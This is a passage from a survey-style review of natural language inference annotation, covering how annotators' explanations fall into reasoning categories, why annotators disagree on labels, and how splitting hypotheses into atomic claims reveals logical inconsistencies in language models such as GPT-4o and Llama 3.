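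| Factual knowledge | Commonly known facts | Not all houses have swimming pools |
| Inferential knowledge | Norms, customs, typical causes | A blue dress doesn't make a girl a flower girl |

The Semantic category includes both equivalence and hypernymy, so two people who cite different word relations can still count as giving the same kind of reason. Mutual exclusion can fall under either Semantic or logical structure conflict.

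The team took 1,002 random items with three explanations each and split any explanation that made more than one inference, which gave 3,108 explanations. One trained annotator classified them all. For 613 items (61.2%), the explanations fell into more than one category. The share was 78% for entailment items, 57% for contradiction items and 48% for neutral items.

Some of this variety could come from how the explanations were split and labeled. Splitting added 102 explanations, so it can account for at most 102 of the 613 mixed items. The annotator also made mistakes. On a separate sample of 201 explanations, a second annotator agreed 89% of the time (kappa of 0.862). If the first annotator was wrong in every disagreement, random errors would make about 29% of uniform items look mixed. Even if both effects were as large as possible, roughly three items in ten would still be mixed.

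A bigger concern is that people can word the same thought differently. The *LITEX* guidelines give two explanations for a contradiction between "tall" and "short". "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" counts as logical structure conflict, while "Tall and short are not the same" counts as Semantic. The second explanation is incomplete, because "tall" and "bearded" are not the same either, yet a man can be both. Its writer probably also assumed that nobody is both tall and short. The two explanations therefore get different categories because of their wording, although the reasoning behind them may be identical.

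The same thing happens with a real item whose premise describes a person standing outside with a pile of coconuts on the ground. The hypothesis is that the person is near a pile of coconuts. One worker wrote that "with" a pile implies "near" a pile, and the annotator classified this explanation as Semantic. Another wrote that if the person is with the pile on the ground, they are near it, and the annotator classified this as Inferential Knowledge. So the 61.2% measures how much people's written explanations vary, and their reasoning probably varies less.

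### The same label for different reasons

The e-SNLI workers were also explaining labels they had not chosen. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the eight categories to two datasets in which annotators explained their own labels. LiveNLI has 122 MultiNLI pairs with at least ten annotators each, and VariErr has 500 pairs with four each. Together they contain 3,337 explanations.

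The team compared explanations from four annotators in each dataset. The four explanations of an item form six pairs, and category agreement is the share of those pairs in which both explanations fall into the same category. If three explanations fall into one category and the fourth falls into another, the agreement is 0.5.

| How the four annotators labeled the item | LiveNLI category agreement | VariErr category agreement |
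|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Three against one | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Two against two | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| All three labels used | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Even when all four annotators chose the same label, their reasons often differed. The LiveNLI figure for full agreement comes from only about 25 items, but the VariErr figure is from about 133.

The item still clearly narrows down the reasons people give. If each annotator had used the categories at their usual rates regardless of the item, agreement would have been only about 0.18 in LiveNLI and 0.23 in VariErr. Part of the difference from the observed agreement comes from the labels, since people who choose "neutral" often say that the premise doesn't mention something.

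The annotators also had strong personal habits in the kinds of knowledge they cited. The four from LiveNLI had 115 items in common, yet one cited inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. Adding factual knowledge brings these figures to 56% and 20%, so an estimate of how often these items need world knowledge would be nearly three times as high if based on the first person's explanations rather than the second's. This may be one reason earlier estimates for other datasets varied so much.

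In one item, the premise gives Henry R. Wray's phone number as (202) 512-8581, and the hypothesis says he can be reached at (555) 512-8581. Three of the LiveNLI annotators answered "contradiction" for reasons that fall into three categories:

- The two numbers do not match (logical structure conflict).
- His number is a different one (Semantic).
- He could have several numbers, but the one given is probably his only contact number (inferential knowledge).

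The third annotator included a step that the other two left out. Two different numbers contradict each other only if Wray has just one, an assumption LoBue and Yates would have called functionality. The other two may have assumed this without writing it down, but we can't tell from their explanations.

Another pair has "highly magnified" in the premise and "amplified" in the hypothesis. Two annotators wrote that the words mean the same, which is equivalence. A third wrote that magnification is a form of amplification, which is hypernymy. All three chose entailment, so their labels don't show that they disagreed about how the words are related.

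Hong and colleagues also found that, after correcting for chance, annotators who gave the same kind of reason agreed on the label more than annotators who chose the same label agreed on the kind of reason. They take this as evidence that differences in reasoning are the main source of variation. But the result is partly due to how the categories are defined, because some of them nearly determine the label. For example, absence of mention mostly occurs with the neutral label, while people can explain an entailment in many ways.

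### When readers also disagree about the label

Asking about a sentence pair in both directions can reveal disagreements that one label would miss. In *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Buis and colleagues (2019) had 12 graduate students label SICK pairs and justify their answers. All 12 agreed that a dog sprinting in the water entails a dog running in the water. When the sentences were swapped, nine chose neutral because not all running is sprinting, but three still chose entailment. One justification was that running and sprinting are "kind of the same" in everyday situations. The first direction is entailment whether "running" is treated as equivalent to "sprinting" or as its hypernym, so the disagreement appeared only in the second.

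The students labeled 224 pairs in both directions, with three students for each direction. Average agreement was 73%, and the students' labels differed from SICK's original labels in 17% of cases. Agreement was 60% on pairs that depend on loosely defined words, such as "hill" and "mountain", compared with 77% on other pairs.

One loosely defined pair received all three labels. The premise is "A man is talking on the phone" and the hypothesis is "A man is making a phone call".

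| Label | Reason given | Implied relation |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Talking on the phone implies a call | Equivalence or hypernymy |
| Neutral | He may not have started the call | Compatibility |
| Contradiction | Making a call rules out talking on the phone | Mutual exclusion |

The third reason makes sense if "making a call" means dialing. The students apparently had different meanings in mind, and the phrases have no single relation until a reader settles on a meaning.

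Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, later re-annotated the whole SICK corpus. They argue that many disagreements arise because some people apply strict logic and others common sense, so the old dispute over world knowledge also occurs within single items. For example, cutting a tomato doesn't strictly entail slicing it, because the pieces could be squares, but most people would accept the inference. The team therefore records a separate label for each standard.

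Under this scheme, an item's category can change along with its label. The team considers "The man is painting" and "The man is drawing" a contradiction under strict logic, since he can't do both to the same picture at the same moment, but a possible entailment in everyday use. The relation then changes from exclusion to something close to equivalence. Even the strict label is debatable, because an ink drawing made with a brush is arguably also a painting.

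Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, classified the causes of disagreement instead of the reasons for a label. They examined 510 MultiNLI items with low agreement. Of these, 450 came from ChaosNLI, which collected 100 labels per item. Their ten causes fall into three groups:

- *Uncertain meaning:* vague words, implied meanings, presuppositions, inferences that are only probable, and garbled sentences.
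- *Gaps in the guidelines:* whether both sentences refer to the same things, what time they refer to, and how to label a question.
- *Annotator habits:* ignoring small additions to the hypothesis, and choosing entailment when the sentences share many words.

About one in seven items had several causes. The two experts agreed moderately well on a shared set of 110 items (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement).

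Knowing why annotators disagreed on an item isn't enough to know how each of them reasoned. In one item, the premise is that technological advances "generally come in waves", and the hypothesis is that advances in electronics come in waves. Of the 100 annotators, 82 chose entailment and 17 neutral. Jiang and de Marneffe attribute the disagreement to the loose relation between "technological" and "electronics". But someone who is certain that electronics is a kind of technology could also choose neutral, because "generally" allows exceptions.

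They also show that a split vote can mean two different things, which the vote counts alone can't distinguish. In one item, Sir James nods after the speaker says "It's absurd", and the hypothesis is that he thinks it's absurd. The vote was 63 for entailment and 35 for neutral, which could reflect different degrees of confidence in the same inference. In another, the premise is that Nur Jahan's father was the Mughal prime minister, and the hypothesis is that her husband was. This is a contradiction if both sentences refer to the same prime minister, but neutral if the two men could have served at different times. Here annotators may be answering different questions, each with full confidence.

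If categories were properties of items, features of the text should help predict the reasons people give. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested one such feature, the presence in the hypothesis of words like "not", "few", "most" and "only", which affect whether a more general word can replace a specific one. Among 498 VariErr items, 23% of hypotheses with such words had at least one explanation that cited a logical conflict, compared with 21% of those without, a difference well within chance.

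Choi found that these words also explained less than 4% of the variation in how much ChaosNLI's annotators disagreed. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) reports that even this weak link disappears in SNLI and MultiNLI items that were not selected for disagreement. The tagger was simple and skipped conditionals, so other features might predict reasons better. But the results fit the earlier problem with presence tags, that a word can appear in an item even if readers don't use it to label the item.

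### What agreement on explanations measures

Annotators classified explanations consistently, with a kappa of 0.862 for e-SNLI, 0.828 for LiveNLI and 0.792 for VariErr. These values are much higher than those for most of the broad tags that experts gave to ANLI items. One could argue that if two people independently find the same kind of reasoning, that reasoning is a property of the item.

But both annotators had read the same explanation. Their agreement shows that they could tell what kind of reason someone had given, but not that another reader of the item would have given the same kind. In LiveNLI, classifiers agreed closely about the explanations, while annotators who had all chosen the same label gave the same kind of reason in only 62% of pairs.

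Annotators also agreed less about word meaning than the overall kappas suggest. In the e-SNLI check, one annotator put 9 explanations in the Semantic category and the other put 14 there. In a sample of 100 explanations from LiveNLI, the counts were 6 and 16. This category matters most for studying equivalence and hypernymy.

A better defense is that relations between words don't depend on what readers write. Sprinting is a kind of running, even if some people treat the two words as synonyms. An item could then strictly have one category if every valid way of reaching its label requires the same knowledge. One-word tests come close to meeting this condition because their sentences differ in only one place. The condition is much harder to establish for naturally written items, since an annotator would have to rule out every other way of reaching the label. LoBue and Yates's proofs have the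 same limitation.

### Splitting the hypothesis into separate claims

In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) split the hypothesis into the small claims it makes, called atoms, and label each one against the premise instead of asking for one reason per item. In one SNLI item labeled contradiction, the premise describes a father and daughter in American colors riding a lawn mower down a street, and the hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand".

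| Atom | Label |
|---|---|
| There are two people | Entailment |
| The two people are men | Contradiction |
| There are people cutting | Entailment |
| There are people cutting grass | Entailment |
| There is a method of cutting grass | Entailment |
| The method is by hand | Contradiction |

Either contradiction is enough to decide the label. One reader could notice that a daughter is not a man, and another that using a riding mower is not cutting grass by hand. Both would be right, so there is no good answer to which contradiction the item tests.

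Labeling atoms still requires judgment. The father and daughter are riding down a street in patriotic clothes, which suggests a parade more than mowing, so "There are people cutting grass" should probably be neutral.

To test models, Srikanth and Rudinger had Llama 3 8B split 1,000 SNLI hypotheses into 3,263 atoms. Each tested model then did three things:

1. It labeled the full pair.
2. It checked whether the hypothesis entails each atom, and the researchers dropped any atom it rejected.
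3. It labeled each remaining atom against the premise.

A model is logically consistent on an item if its answers follow these rules:

- If it labels the pair "entailment", it must label every atom "entailment".
- If it labels the pair "contradiction", it must label at least one atom "contradiction".
- If it labels the pair "neutral", it must label at least one atom "neutral" and none "contradiction".

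The last column shows accuracy when the researchers worked out the overall label from the model's answers about the atoms.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistent overall | Consistent when right | Consistent when wrong | Accuracy from atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8% | 84.0% | 86.8% | 59.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 87.9% | 89.6% | 74.8% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 84.2% | 89.5% | 46.3% | 84.8% |
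| Llama 3 8B | 85.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% | 41.2% | 82.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 80.9% | 85.9% | 54.4% | 78.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.1% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 46.9% | 74.9% |

These models are now well behind the best, but comparing the columns is still useful. GPT-4o mini had the highest accuracy, while GPT-4o was more consistent. Even when the models labeled the full pair correctly, their answers about the atoms conflicted with that label 10% to 20% of the time. When GPT-4o was wrong, it was still consistent on about three items in four. Some of those answers may be defensible despite differing from the official label, which would be worth checking by hand.

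Some inconsistencies are not reasoning errors, because the rules have exceptions. Suppose the premise is "Ann brought wine or beer, but not both" and the hypothesis is "Ann brought wine and beer". The pair is a contradiction, but "Ann brought wine" and "Ann brought beer" are each neutral, so a perfect reasoner would break the second rule.

Defining entailment as "very probably" true causes another problem. If a hypothesis consists of three independent atoms, each 92% likely, the chance that all are true is 0.92³, or about 78%. With a threshold of 90%, each atom is an entailment but the whole hypothesis is neutral, which breaks the third rule. It is unclear how many SNLI items are like this.

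Srikanth and Rudinger read 50 of GPT-4o's inconsistent items and found other causes. Sometimes the model wrongly rejected an atom whose phrasing is rare in SNLI, such as "The thing the person is riding on is a sidewalk" for the hypothesis that a man is riding on the sidewalk. The atoms also replace specific words with more general ones, so "the man dances" produces "there is a person". Splitting can therefore make an item depend on hypernymy when it didn't before, and models sometimes failed at this step. Missing atoms were less of a problem, since 49 of 50 sets in a separate random sample covered everything in the hypothesis.

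The method also lets researchers group items by the specific claim they test. Srikanth and Rudinger used neutral SNLI pairs with an added sentence that makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For each item, they identified the atom that the added sentence affects most, and found that 1,761 test items depend on 349 distinct atoms. They calculated how likely a model is to get two items about the same atom both right or both wrong.

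For GPT-4o, this probability was 88.7%. Its accuracy on these items was 92.6%, so the probability would be 0.926² + 0.074², or 86.3%, if its errors were scattered at random. Its mistakes therefore clustered only slightly around particular claims.

Two items with the same claim, "The people are tall," show that context can matter more than the claim. In one, four hikers with long legs step across several logs at once. In the other, two workers can easily touch the top of a train. The first detail makes it more likely that the people are tall, but several models got that item wrong, while every model got the second one right.
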